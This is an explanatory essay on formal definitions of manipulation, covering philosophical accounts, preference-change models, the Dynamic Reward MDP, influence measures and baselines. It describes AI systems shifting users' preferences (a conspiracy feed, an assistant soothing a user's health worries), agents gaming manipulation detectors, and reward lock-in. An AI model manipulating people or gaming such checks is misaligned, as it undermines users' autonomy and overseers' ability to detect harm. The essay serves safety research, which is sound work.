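# Defining manipulation mathematically: preference shift, baselines and what they leave out

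## What a definition of manipulation has to get right

Manipulation is a way of changing what people want, believe or do that most of us distinguish from both honest persuasion and force. Philosophers have tried since the late 1970s to explain what sets it apart, and artificial intelligence researchers have more recently tried to define it with a formula.

Suppose a woman is about to go out for bread when a friend tells her the shop is closed, so she stays home. Now suppose a man opens an app every evening to watch gardening videos. The company has tuned the app's feed to keep him watching, and conspiracy videos begin to appear in it. Some months later, he believes the conspiracies and wants to watch little else. In both cases, something outside the person changed what they wanted to do, but only the man seems to have been manipulated.

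Most people would easily reach both verdicts, but it is much harder to find a rule that gives both. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes reviews the attempts he knows of to separate good advice from manipulation and judges the problem unsolved. He guesses that no precise definition exists, or at least none that would help anyone build a safe AI system.

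### Preferences, policies and baselines

A *preference* is whatever ranks higher in a person's evaluations, such as gardening videos over conspiracy videos. Formal work represents preferences as a utility function or a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or step and may change over time. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the influencing party does in each situation. The feed's policy picks the next video based on what the man has watched so far, and the friend's policy might simply be to mention closed shops to people in coats. The influencing party is usually called an "agent", whether it is a person, a company or a program, and the word doesn't imply that it has a mind.

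Suppose the man's interest in conspiracy videos rose from 1 to 7 on a ten-point scale. That is a *preference shift* of six points, but the feed may not have caused all of it. Perhaps his brother-in-law constantly talks about conspiracies and would have brought him to 3 without the app. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened under other conditions, and a *baseline* is the counterfactual course of preferences we compare with the actual one. Here the baseline is the rise from 1 to 3. The feed's *influence* is the gap between the actual course and the baseline, which is four points. Influence in this sense can be good or bad, and a good teacher has a lot of it. Manipulation is influence that wrongs or subverts the person, and the dispute is about what makes influence manipulative.

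Beliefs and preferences are hard to separate, because changing a belief can change a preference. The woman likes bread as much as she did before her friend changed her belief, but someone who learns how a farm treats its hens may lose the taste for eggs. Byrnes also observes that plain, true information can change what a person wants.

### What philosophers have proposed

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) is the best overview of the philosophical debate. In its opening example, Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and is considering other tactics. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, lead her to doubt her own judgement, or let her know that he will sulk. People could reasonably call any of these manipulation, but what they share is hard to identify.

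An old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a perfect example if it worked the way people imagine, because the message would move the viewer without any deliberation. Taken literally, this idea excludes everything on Irving's list, because Tonya deliberates throughout. A looser version counts all non-rational influence as manipulation. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", and many have read "perverts" along those lines. But this version includes too much. A graphic picture of a smoker's disease may tell the smoker nothing new and work entirely through fear, yet it is not obviously manipulative. Massimo Renzo proposes, more carefully, that the manipulator exploits the target's capacity to respond to reasons so that the target responds to them badly. This fits more of the cases, but it leaves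 open whether the reasons that count are moral or prudential, and whether they are reasons as the target sees them or as they really are.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how the person decides. Influence is covert when the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both open, and deception is one way of keeping influence hidden. The definition also divides nudges, the small changes to a choice setting that steer people without forcing them. Nutrition labels are not manipulative under this definition, while putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria looks manipulative, though perhaps justified.

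The standard counterexample is a guilt trip that the target sees through. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father would rather she saved the money, so he spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. Janice may understand what he is doing, but she still feels guilty and cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the strategy and failed, so there was only an attempt at manipulation. That is a fair account of a guilt-tripper who gets caught and fails, but it fits Janice's father poorly, because he acted openly and got what he wanted.

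A third family of views treats manipulation as trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, although it rejects it. In Noggle's 1996 version, beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and manipulation is the attempt to make someone fall short of them. A belief should be true and relevant, a desire should follow what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and an emotion should draw attention to what matters in the situation. The ideals are those the influencer holds for the target. This account covers Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and baseless jealousy, but not emotional blackmail. If Tonya gives in because Irving will otherwise sulk for a week, her belief that he will sulk is true.

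Barnhill thinks Noggle's version is also too broad. In one of her invented cases, an adviser tells a president that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected. The president acts on this advice and is more self-interested than he ought to be, but Barnhill does not think the adviser manipulated him. She therefore adds the condition that the person must fall short in ways that are typically, or in the present context probably, against their own interest.

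The view that manipulation is pressure best fits cases like emotional blackmail and nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will plainly be upset if he refuses. The doctor has neither persuaded nor forced him. On this view, manipulation falls between persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion, which involves the most. Iago is a counterexample because he puts no pressure on anyone when he drops a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello. Most defenders of the view accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate someone.

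Joel Rudinow in effect defined manipulation in 1978 as trickery or pressure, which leaves unexplained why one word covers both. Noggle's answer, in a 2025 book, is that both induce a mistake. The tricked person adopts a faulty belief or feeling, and the pressured person acts against their better judgement. Whether pressure works that way is disputed. Shlomo Cohen, also writing in 2025, gives up on necessary and sufficient conditions and describes a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and lacking transparency, that an influence can have to varying degrees. Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), likewise doubts that one definition will cover every case and offers two. He also separates the definition from the final moral verdict, since a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient for the sake of the patient's health. That separation is worth keeping because an influence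 can wrong someone in the way it works and still be justified on balance.

### Seven test cases

These disputes depend on a fairly small set of examples. The seven below cover most of the issues, each with the verdict most people would probably give, though how much people actually agree is an empirical question.

1. *The closed shop.* A friend truthfully tells a woman that the shop is closed, and she no longer wants to walk there. This is not manipulation.

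2. *The philosophy lesson.* Someone asks an assistant about the history of philosophy and comes away caring about different things. The example comes from the AI researcher Max Harms, whom Byrnes quotes. The change goes deeper than a cancelled errand, since it reaches the person's values, but it is a legitimate change and not manipulation.

3. *The conspiracy feed.* Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone, a choice they also turn into a small formal model. Bob as he starts out would want the system never to show him such content, even if he were to become a believer. Once he is a believer he wants it always. If the system converts him, most people would call that manipulation.

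4. *The open guilt trip.* Janice sees what her father is doing and gives up her holiday all the same. This is manipulation, with Susser and colleagues dissenting. Guilt alone does not settle the matter: in a companion case Janice has embezzled money, her father spends the weekend telling her to give it back, and Barnhill sees no manipulation there.

5. *The selected true facts.* Sunstein asks about a campaign advertisement that quotes an opponent accurately but out of context, to make him look ridiculous and frightening. The effect is easy to reproduce with numbers. Dora expects restaurant A to be a 6 out of ten and restaurant B to be an 8, when in truth they are a 3 and a 5. An acquaintance with a stake in A shows her honest reviews of B, and only of B, until she correctly expects a 5. Now she picks A, hoping for a 6, and gets a 3. Every review was genuine and her beliefs are nearer the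 truth than before, but she eats worse. When someone selects the facts for that purpose, it is manipulation.

6. *The welcomed brainwashing.* A group isolates a man, rebuilds most of his values and receives his sincere thanks. This is manipulation in spite of the thanks. A brainwashed person, as Byrnes remarks, is by definition happy about it in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues have a milder relative of the case: Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well, the assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, and it soothes her worries about her health instead. Alice ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

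7. *The requested shield.* A woman knows that a political movement is aiming propaganda at her, and she asks an assistant to keep it out of her sight. Her views stay where they were, when otherwise they would have drifted. This is help, and not manipulation.

The shield is a complicated case because the assistant is deliberately steering what the woman will come to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her going back. That may be right on balance, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. The woman with the shield has asked for a particular kind of help, which removes most of the objection to the steering. But consent has limits, and readers commenting under Byrnes's post disagreed about how much it settles. One argued that when people agree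 to be manipulated, the result is guidance, therapy or coaching. Another answered that a fair number of people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them.

Several obvious tests for manipulation fail on this list. Checking whether the information is true does not distinguish the closed shop from Dora's reviews, and checking whether the person later approves does not distinguish the philosophy lesson from the brainwashing. Looking for a large effect compared with doing nothing also fails, because the shield and the feed both have one.

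### Four demands on a formula

A legal definition can be rough because a judge can examine the particular case. Sunstein, who proposes a right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for it. A formula has to work without a judge, and it matters most where no human planned the influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems (2023)* starts from the worry that AI systems might manipulate people without their designers intending it. To be useful there, a mathematical definition has to classify cases correctly, be possible to compute or estimate, avoid counting ordinary help as manipulation, and keep working when an agent optimises against it.

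A definition of manipulation should at least sort the cases correctly, and even that is hard. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that an AI system might pursue on behalf of a person whose preferences change. Each either tended to allow undesirable influence or was so cautious that, in many settings, the system's best option was to do nothing.

Definitions of manipulation are also difficult to compute or estimate because they need inputs that are hard to obtain. In the example of the gardening man, the result depended on the 3, the interest he would have had without the feed, which nobody ever observes. Noggle's definition needs somebody to specify the ideals for belief, desire and emotion. Byrnes finds worth considering a definition on which an agent manipulates people if it pushes them away from the conclusions they would reach with unlimited time to reflect. But he wonders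 whether such reflection has a definite result at all, since the person might go mad, and he does not know how one would train a system to aim at it.

A definition of manipulation can easily forbid ordinary help by accident. Harms could not find a formal line between counsel and manipulation, so he suggested, as a stopgap, penalizing an AI system for both, based on how far a person's values move from where they would have been had the system done nothing. He conceded that this would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought Harms had conceded too little, because true facts can also change what people want. After a reply from Harms, Byrnes allowed that he might have overstated the point, but the penalty would still discourage the philosophy conversation.

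Finally, a definition has to hold up under optimisation. *Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies the letter of a target but defeats its purpose, and an agent that searches hard enough will tend to find such behaviour wherever it exists. A ban on false statements would still let Dora's acquaintance use his reviews. If the ban covers influence that people regret, the easiest way to comply may be to make sure they never regret it. Byrnes fears a slower version, in which a system that respects social norms gradually shifts those norms while classifying its actions as helpful advice.

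One commenter on his post wrote that, to get past a manipulation detector, an agent needs only to find an action that changes what the person does without triggering it. Another replied that a system that really aims to avoid manipulating people, by their own standards, has no reason to look for such actions. That may well be true, but someone first has to give the system that aim, and a workable definition of manipulation was supposed to help with that.

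## Modelling a person whose preferences change

A mathematical definition of manipulation needs a model of the person, and the simplest model is a list of numbers. For the man whose gardening feed filled up with conspiracy videos, preferences at time t are a vector, u_t, with one entry for gardening and one for conspiracies. At the start u_0 = (8, 1), so he cares a lot about gardening and hardly at all about conspiracies. Each video is also a vector, x, whose entries are the amounts of each topic in it. The video's value to him is the product u_t · x, which we get by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results.

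A video on pruning roses is (1, 0), so it is worth 8 to him. A video about a secret plot to control the world's seeds is (0.3, 0.7), so it is worth 8 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7 = 3.1. Some months later his preferences are (2, 7). The pruning video is now worth 2, and the seed plot video is worth 2 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.7 = 5.5. He now prefers the seed plot video, although neither video has changed.

Many models leave out the time index t and so treat preferences as fixed. Economists often infer preferences from choices, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) explain in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, and recommender systems do much the same with clicks. This works only if the preference existed before the choice and does not change afterwards. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review several decades of research suggesting that preferences often don't meet these conditions.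 People plan to wait for a larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one when it is close. They view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds are the same. After choosing between two things, people often come to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no firm preference to begin with.

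### What moves the numbers

Anyone who wants to predict u_t needs a rule for how it changes. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model people whose preferences move towards content that they consume and like, and away from content that they consume and dislike. A simple rule with this property is

u_{t+1} = u_t + η (u_t · x) x

where η sets the speed of the change and the bracket is how much the person likes the item. When the bracket is positive, the preferences move towards x, and when it is negative they move away.

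Suppose the man starts at (1, 0.2), on a new scale where a negative number means dislike, and η is 0.5. Each pure conspiracy video, (0, 1), raises his interest in conspiracies by half. It goes from 0.2 to 0.3, then to 0.45, and after four videos it is 1.01, slightly more than his interest in gardening. A neighbour who starts at (1, −0.2) and watches the same four videos ends up firmly hostile to conspiracies, at −1.01.

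A feed can still overcome the neighbour's dislike of conspiracies by pairing them with gardening. Suppose it shows him a video that is mostly about gardening with some conspiracy mixed in, (0.8, 0.6). He likes it, since 1 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68, and the rule raises his interest in conspiracies from −0.2 to just above zero. The same arithmetic would describe a teacher who slips some chemistry into a cooking lesson.

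Kanwal and Tran report that some models let preferences jump abruptly from one pattern to another, and that others let them vary with hunger or arousal. Franklin and colleagues propose a looser framework in which preference and behaviour cause each other, and a person's skills and surroundings affect both. For example, people tend to prefer activities they find easy, so practice can create a preference.

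In all of these models, people have little control over how their preferences change. The economists Bernheim, Braghieri, Martínez-Marquina and Zuckerman give them more in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021). In their theory, people choose the outlook by which they will judge their own experiences, so they have a motive to choose a convenient one.

In a much simplified example, a sailor has to move to the mountains. By his present outlook, life there is worth 2. If he learned to love the mountains, he would value life there at 8, but he would also sell his boat, and by his present outlook life there without it is worth −1. His decision depends on the weight, w, that he gives to his new outlook. Changing is worth 8w − (1 − w), or 9w − 1, and not changing is worth 2, so he changes if w is more than a third. Bernheim and his co-authors call this weight mindset flexibility.

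The sailor changes himself, and it would be odd to say that anyone manipulated him. But other people can arrange someone's circumstances so that a new outlook becomes convenient. The group that isolates a man to rebuild his values may need to do little else if agreeing with the members is the only comfortable way to live among them.

### Whether tastes change at all

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that economists explain such cases by treating tastes as stable over time and much the same from one person to the next. In their view, behaviour changes because prices, incomes and information change, and because people build up skills and habits through what they consume. In one of their examples, someone who listens to a lot of good music comes to want more of it because he gets more enjoyment from each hour of listening, while his underlying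 taste for musical enjoyment stays the same.

This account and the drift account can fit the same choices exactly. In the drift account, the gardening man's tastes went from (8, 1) to (2, 7). Suppose instead that his tastes stayed at (8, 1), but experience changed what he gets out of each topic, so that he now gets a quarter as much as before from gardening and seven times as much from conspiracies. The pruning video is then worth 8 × 0.25 = 2 and the seed plot 2 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.7 = 5.5, the same as when we let his tastes change. We therefore cannot tell from a record of what he watches whether his tastes or his habits changed.

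The choice between the accounts matters if we define manipulation as a kind of preference shift. If tastes never shift, that definition implies that nobody has ever been manipulated, which is absurd. A follower of Stigler and Becker would have to define manipulation by its effect on information and habits instead. This fits Dora's case well, since the acquaintance who showed her the restaurant reviews changed only her beliefs. It also fits the conspiracy feed, which gave the man false beliefs and a habit. But music lessons build a habit too, so the definition would still have to separate good habits from bad ones, or good ways of forming habits from bad ways.

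On the drift account, by contrast, preference shifts are far too common to define manipulation, since every enjoyable video and every good lesson causes one. If people also choose some of their preferences, the target may be partly responsible for a shift, and we would have to ask who made the shift convenient.

Some of the reversals that Kanwal and Tran describe occur when neither the outcomes nor the information has changed, which is hard to reconcile with a literal belief in stable tastes. However, they trace much of the effect of choosing on liking to learning and inference, which is closer to what Stigler and Becker had in mind. The dispute probably matters less for a definition of manipulation than it seems to, because the feed changed something in the gardening man, and the objection to how it did so applies whatever we call the thing that changed.

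Carroll and colleagues mostly avoid the dispute by modelling something broader than preferences. A person's *cognitive state*, written θ, is everything about them that affects how they evaluate outcomes at a given moment, including their beliefs and moods. Informally, the reward function for θ is whatever the best available learning technique would produce from the person's current evaluations. One odd consequence is that when a man has just eaten breakfast and no longer wants it, a learning technique might record a new reward function. Carroll and colleagues think satiation and mere changes of belief should generally not count as changes of reward, but current techniques do not separate them from preferences, and separating them completely looks very hard.

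### The Dynamic Reward MDP

The usual model of an agent that acts step by step is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function that scores each step and never changes. The best policy has the highest expected total score over a fixed number of steps, H, called the horizon.

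Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *Dynamic Reward MDP* (DR-MDP), which has five elements. One of their examples is a version of the video game Overcooked in which a person and a robot make soup together.

- S is the set of states of the outside world. In the game, a state records where the players, onions and plates are.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states. Here θ is a number between 0 and 1. It is how much the player likes delivering onions to the pot, and 1 − θ is how much they like delivering plates of soup.
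- A is the set of actions open to the agent. The robot can move around the kitchen, and it can also stand in the player's way.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the transition function. Given the current state, the current cognitive state and the agent's action, it gives the probability of each pair of next state and next cognitive state.
- {R_θ} is a family of reward functions, one for each θ, and each of them scores every possible step (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). In the game, R_θ adds the gain in score to θ for an onion delivered, or to 1 − θ for a plate.

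The transition function covers both the world and the person's mind because each can affect the other. In this version of the game, people come to enjoy what they do. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0. A player who starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates, reaches 0.5 after delivering one onion and 0.75 after two. The robot can cause this shift without communicating anything. If it blocks the plates, the player, who also wants a high score, will eventually deliver onions instead.

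A reward function in this model scores the state of the world, the agent's action and the next state, but not the change from one θ to another. So a person in the model can object to a particular action that would change them, but the model cannot directly express a *meta-preference*, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. An example is "Change my mind by argument or not at all." Carroll and colleagues list this among the limitations of their model, and it is a serious one for a theory of manipulation because many complaints about manipulation express meta-preferences.

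### Two Bobs and no best policy

The model of Bob and the conspiracy content is even smaller than the kitchen model. The outside world has only one state, so we can ignore it. Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced, and he begins in the natural one. At each step the system either shows him conspiracies or does nothing. Showing them puts him in the influenced state at the next step, and doing nothing puts him in the natural state, even if he was influenced before.

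Natural Bob scores being shown conspiracies at −100, and influenced Bob scores it at +100. The calculation also requires scores for doing nothing. We can take these from another example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman off her couch. She scores being left alone at 10 when tired and at −100 once energised.

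| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's scores | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's scores | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies to every step, whatever state Bob is in, so natural Bob's −100 also applies on evenings when he would be a believer. A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it has the highest expected total when R_θ alone scores every step.

Suppose there are three steps, and the system shows conspiracies on k of them. Natural Bob's total is 10(3 − k) − 100k, or 30 − 110k. This is highest when k is 0, so by his scores the system should never show them. Influenced Bob's total is 100k − 100(3 − k), or 200k − 300. This is highest when k is 3, so by his scores the system should always show them. No policy can do both, and tossing a coin at each step doesn't help, because the average k is then between 0 and 3, which is best by neither set of scores.

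A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy π maximises the expected sum of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) for every θ in Θ, the set of θ the person could reach. The closed shop example is not ambiguous, because the woman would want her friend to tell her about the shop whether we ask her before or after she hears the news.

The exact numbers in the table matter little. Bob's case stays ambiguous as long as natural Bob would rather have nothing than conspiracies and influenced Bob has the opposite preference. Multiplying natural Bob's row by ten would not change the result, because the definition never compares his points with influenced Bob's.

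The size of the numbers matters once someone adds the two Bobs' points together, and a critic could object that −100 is too mild. If natural Bob hates the idea of becoming a believer, perhaps his score for the first conspiracy video should be far lower, and lower still when there are many evenings to come. Carroll and colleagues reply that they chose values Bob might plausibly report if asked in each state. They add that if natural Bob may raise his objection until it outweighs the believer's enjoyment, the believer may raise his score in return, and so on without end. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust any method that depends on comparing the two scales.

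A cognitive state counts only if some policy gives it a chance of occurring, so the believer's scores count only because the system is able to turn Bob into one. If it couldn't, only natural Bob's scores would count, and doing nothing would clearly be best. By the same reasoning, a new brainwashing technique could make a previously clear case ambiguous, even if nobody ever used it.

Normative ambiguity is not a test for manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues don't present it as one. A woman who asks an assistant to shield her from propaganda might well want the shield gone if the propaganda had reached her and worked. Her two possible selves disagree about the shield, just as the two Bobs disagree about the conspiracies, but the assistant is still helping her by providing it.

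### Why adding θ to the state does not settle the matter

The problem may seem to come from leaving Bob's cognitive state out of the model's state. His cognitive state is a fact about the world, so we could include it. There would then be one state with natural Bob and another with influenced Bob, and a single reward function could give different scores in each. This is an ordinary MDP, which always has a best policy.

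The difficulty returns when we try to write down the single reward function. Suppose the system shows conspiracies to natural Bob, who has become influenced by the end of the step. We could enter −100, his score at the beginning, or +100, his score at the end. There are also two candidates the next evening, when the system shows conspiracies to a Bob who already believes them. He scores that evening at +100, but natural Bob scored it at −100. The single reward function can hold only one score for each step, whereas the DR-MDP keeps both.

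The most obvious choice is to score each step by the preferences Bob has when that step begins. Over three steps, always showing conspiracies then earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 30. Over only two steps, doing nothing would still score higher. If natural Bob's preferences are used to score every step instead, always showing conspiracies earns −300 and doing nothing again earns 30. Both choices give valid MDPs with the same states, actions and transitions, but their optimal policies are opposites.

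Carroll and colleagues also prove that, for any way of scoring a whole history of events and the person's cognitive states, there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. In this MDP, the state records the entire history so far, and the whole score is given as reward at the last step. A problem with changing preferences can therefore always be converted into one with a fixed reward function, but somebody must first decide which version of Bob does the scoring.

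## Influence as a departure from a baseline

We can first ask a simpler question, whether the system changed Bob's preferences and by how much. This lets us put off choosing which of the two Bobs' preferences to use to score the system's actions.

Carroll and colleagues define influence along these lines. They compare the agent's policy, π, with the *inaction policy*, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. Under either policy the person passes through a series of cognitive states, (θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1}), which we can call a preference trajectory. Nobody can predict a person exactly, so each policy gives every possible trajectory some probability. The probabilities under the inaction policy make up the person's *natural evolution*. A policy influences the person if it gives different probabilities:

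P(trajectory | π) ≠ P(trajectory | π_noop)

On each of three evenings, Bob is either natural (N) or influenced (I), and he starts out natural. If the system does nothing, his trajectory is N, N, N. If it shows him conspiracies every evening, the trajectory is N, I, I, because each showing takes effect the next evening. The trajectories differ, so the system influenced him in the second case.

Now suppose Bob is already a believer on the first evening. In this model he recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone, so his natural evolution is I, N, N. If the system keeps showing him conspiracies, he stays at I, I, I. The system has influenced him even though his preferences never change, because it kept him from recovering. If the system does nothing, his preferences change from I to N, but the system has not influenced him.

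Asking whether a system influenced Bob makes sense only relative to a baseline. Carroll and colleagues ask which baseline to use and choose inaction. Other baselines are possible and give different results on the test cases, but any baseline requires a way to measure departure from it.

### From yes or no to how much

The definition counts any difference in the probabilities, however small, as influence. Max Harms, the source of the philosophy lesson example, met this problem in 2024 while writing scoring rules for an imaginary AI system. One rule took away 200 points for manipulation. He noticed that if almost every action has a tiny chance of changing someone's values, the system would lose 200 points for almost every action.

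We therefore want to quantify the feed's influence. Suppose that without the feed, the brother-in-law's influence would give the gardening man a 50% chance of being a believer by the end of the year. The feed raises that chance to 70%.

| | Believer | Not a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the feed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With the feed | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The *total variation distance* between the two rows is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

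½ (|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|) = 0.2

We halve the sum because any probability that leaves one column turns up in the other, so we would otherwise count it twice. The distance is 0 when the rows are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Here, this distance means that among a hundred men like this one, we would expect the feed to change how the year ends for at least twenty.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* uses ratios instead of differences. For each outcome, we take the logarithm of the actual probability divided by the baseline probability, weight it by the actual probability, and add up the results:

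0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

The divergence measures roughly how much the actual outcomes would surprise someone who expected the baseline. It isn't symmetric, so swapping the two rows changes it to 0.087. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the policy makes something possible that could never have happened under the baseline. When the system turns natural Bob into a believer, the total variation distance is 1 and the divergence is infinite.

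The two measures can rank influences differently. Suppose one app raises a user's chance of joining a cult from one in a million to one in a thousand, and another raises a user's chance of preferring tea to coffee from 50% to 50.1%. The total variation distance is about 0.001 in both cases. But the divergence is about 0.006 for the first app and 0.000002 for the second, so by that measure the first app's influence is nearly 3,000 times greater. Someone worried about rare and drastic changes would therefore prefer the divergence to total variation, which is more useful for measuring how many people a system affects.

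Neither measure depends on how different the preferences are from each other. If a feed moves a fifth of its users from roses to tulips, the distance is 0.2, and it is also 0.2 if they move from roses to conspiracies. We could use a measure that treats the second change as larger, but then somebody has to decide how far roses are from tulips and from conspiracies, which is already partly a judgement about which changes matter.

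### What averages hide

The result also depends on what we apply the measure to. Imagine a town of 50 gardeners and 50 believers in conspiracies, none of whom would change if nobody interfered. A feed then turns every gardener into a believer and every believer into a gardener.

| | Without the feed | With the feed |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 people | gardener, then gardener | gardener, then believer |
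| Other 50 people | believer, then believer | believer, then gardener |

At the end of the year, the town has 50 gardeners and 50 believers with or without the feed, so the average interest in conspiracies is the same and the distance between the two final populations is 0. The feed changed everyone, but a researcher who surveyed the town only at the end would conclude that it had no effect.

Comparing trajectories reveals the change. Without the feed, half the town follows "gardener, then gardener" and half follows "believer, then believer". With the feed, nobody follows either trajectory, so the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions is 1, the maximum. The comparison also reveals temporary changes, such as a man who believes in conspiracies for two months and then recovers.

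Even comparing trajectories can miss influence, because the definition compares probabilities and not individual histories. Suppose a man left to himself is equally likely to end up for or against a new bypass. A campaigner with complete control over him tosses a coin and makes him a supporter if it lands heads and an opponent if it lands tails. The chances are even with or without the campaigner, so by the definition the campaigner has no influence, although he decided the man's opinion. To detect this influence, we would have to know what this man would have thought without the campaigner, which nobody can observe once the campaigner has acted.

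### Choosing the baseline

There are at least five possible baselines. We could compare the gardening man's present preferences with those he started with, those he would have developed without any feed, or those he would have developed with a different feed, such as last year's version or one that picks videos at random. We could also switch the feed off for a single moment and compare what follows, or ask how much influence someone who requests gardening videos would normally expect.

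The table below applies four of these to the test cases and counts changes in beliefs and emotions as well as in preferences. It leaves out the comparison with a different system because the results depend entirely on which system we choose.

| Case | Manipulation? | Influence relative to starting preferences? | Relative to inaction throughout? | Relative to inaction for one step? | Beyond what the request implies? |
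|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed shop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philosophy lesson | No | Yes | Yes | A little at a time | No |
| Conspiracy feed | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little at a time | Yes |
| Open guilt trip | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little at a time | Yes |
| Selected true facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little at a time | Yes |
| Welcomed brainwashing | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little at a time | Yes |
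| Requested shield | No | No | Yes | Hardly any | No |

Researchers who work on side effects also have to choose a baseline. They want to stop an AI agent from making changes that its task does not require, so they must define what counts as a change. Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors compare the starting state, inaction throughout and inaction for one step as baselines, and their examples apply well to people.

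### Starting preferences

The simplest method is to compare a person with their own past, because this requires only a record, not a counterfactual. It also gives the right answer for the woman who asked an assistant to keep propaganda away from her, since her views don't change.

People change without anyone's help, and this measure counts that change as influence. A boy who uses a maths app from age twelve to fifteen will probably lose interest in some of his old hobbies, and by this measure the app influenced him. If the developers penalise the app for that influence, the best way for it to avoid the penalty is to keep him as he was at twelve.

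In an example from Krakovna and her co-authors, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. An agent that must keep the world close to its starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the customer would change that state by eating the sushi. An agent that must keep a person close to their starting preferences likewise has a reason to remove anything that might change those preferences.

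Carroll and colleagues describe a related problem they call reward lock-in. They consider a system that scores every step by a person's initial preferences. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to show him conspiracies forever. If he recovers by chance, its best policy is to make him a believer again, whatever he now wants. Retraining the system from time to time may not help, since a Bob whom it has kept a believer will ask for more of the same. Here the initial preferences are used to judge the system's actions rather than to measure influence, but both uses favour a person who never changes.

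### Doing nothing throughout

Using inaction as the baseline solves the problem of the growing boy. He would have lost interest in his old hobbies even if the app had done nothing, so that change is part of his natural evolution and is not attributed to the app.

However, it is often unclear what doing nothing would be. A feed that does nothing might show a blank screen, list videos in upload order, or not exist at all. If Janice's father had said nothing about her holiday, she might have taken his silence for disapproval. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but they think the idea is still useful for theory. Where it is especially hard to define, they recommend more caution about influence. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't provide a baseline to use in calculations.

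How long the influence lasts also matters. If the friend had not told the woman that the shop was closed, she would have walked there and found out ten minutes later. From then on her beliefs would have been the same either way, so the friend's influence on them lasted only ten minutes. The feed's influence on the gardening man may last for years.

Harms built a comparison with inaction into his 2024 formula for a *corrigible* AI system, which is one that leaves people able to correct it. He wanted the system to empower the person it serves, who would then get what they value by acting on their values. But a system that aims only at this has no reason not to replace the person's values if doing so would increase their power. He therefore multiplied empowerment by a second term:

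corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π_0))

Here V is the person's values and π_0 is the inaction policy, which Harms calls the null policy. The function sim measures how similar the two probability distributions are. It equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. For example, sim could be e^(−D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The feed that raised the man's chance of becoming a believer from 50% to 70% had a divergence of 0.082, so with that choice its similarity is 0.92 and it loses 8% of its empowerment score. A policy that influences people can still score higher than one that doesn't. With an empowerment of 10 and a similarity of 0.92, it scores 9.2, while a policy with an empowerment of 9 and no influence scores 9.

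Harms conceded that this stopgap would discourage even a talk about the history of philosophy. He used it because it works in toy problems, but he also saw that the system might go further and brainwash people into unlearning the values they had gained from its earlier help.

Krakovna and her co-authors give a similar example, in which a vase is on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge and an agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the baseline is what would happen if the agent never acted, the vase breaks in the baseline. An agent penalized for departing from that baseline therefore has a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

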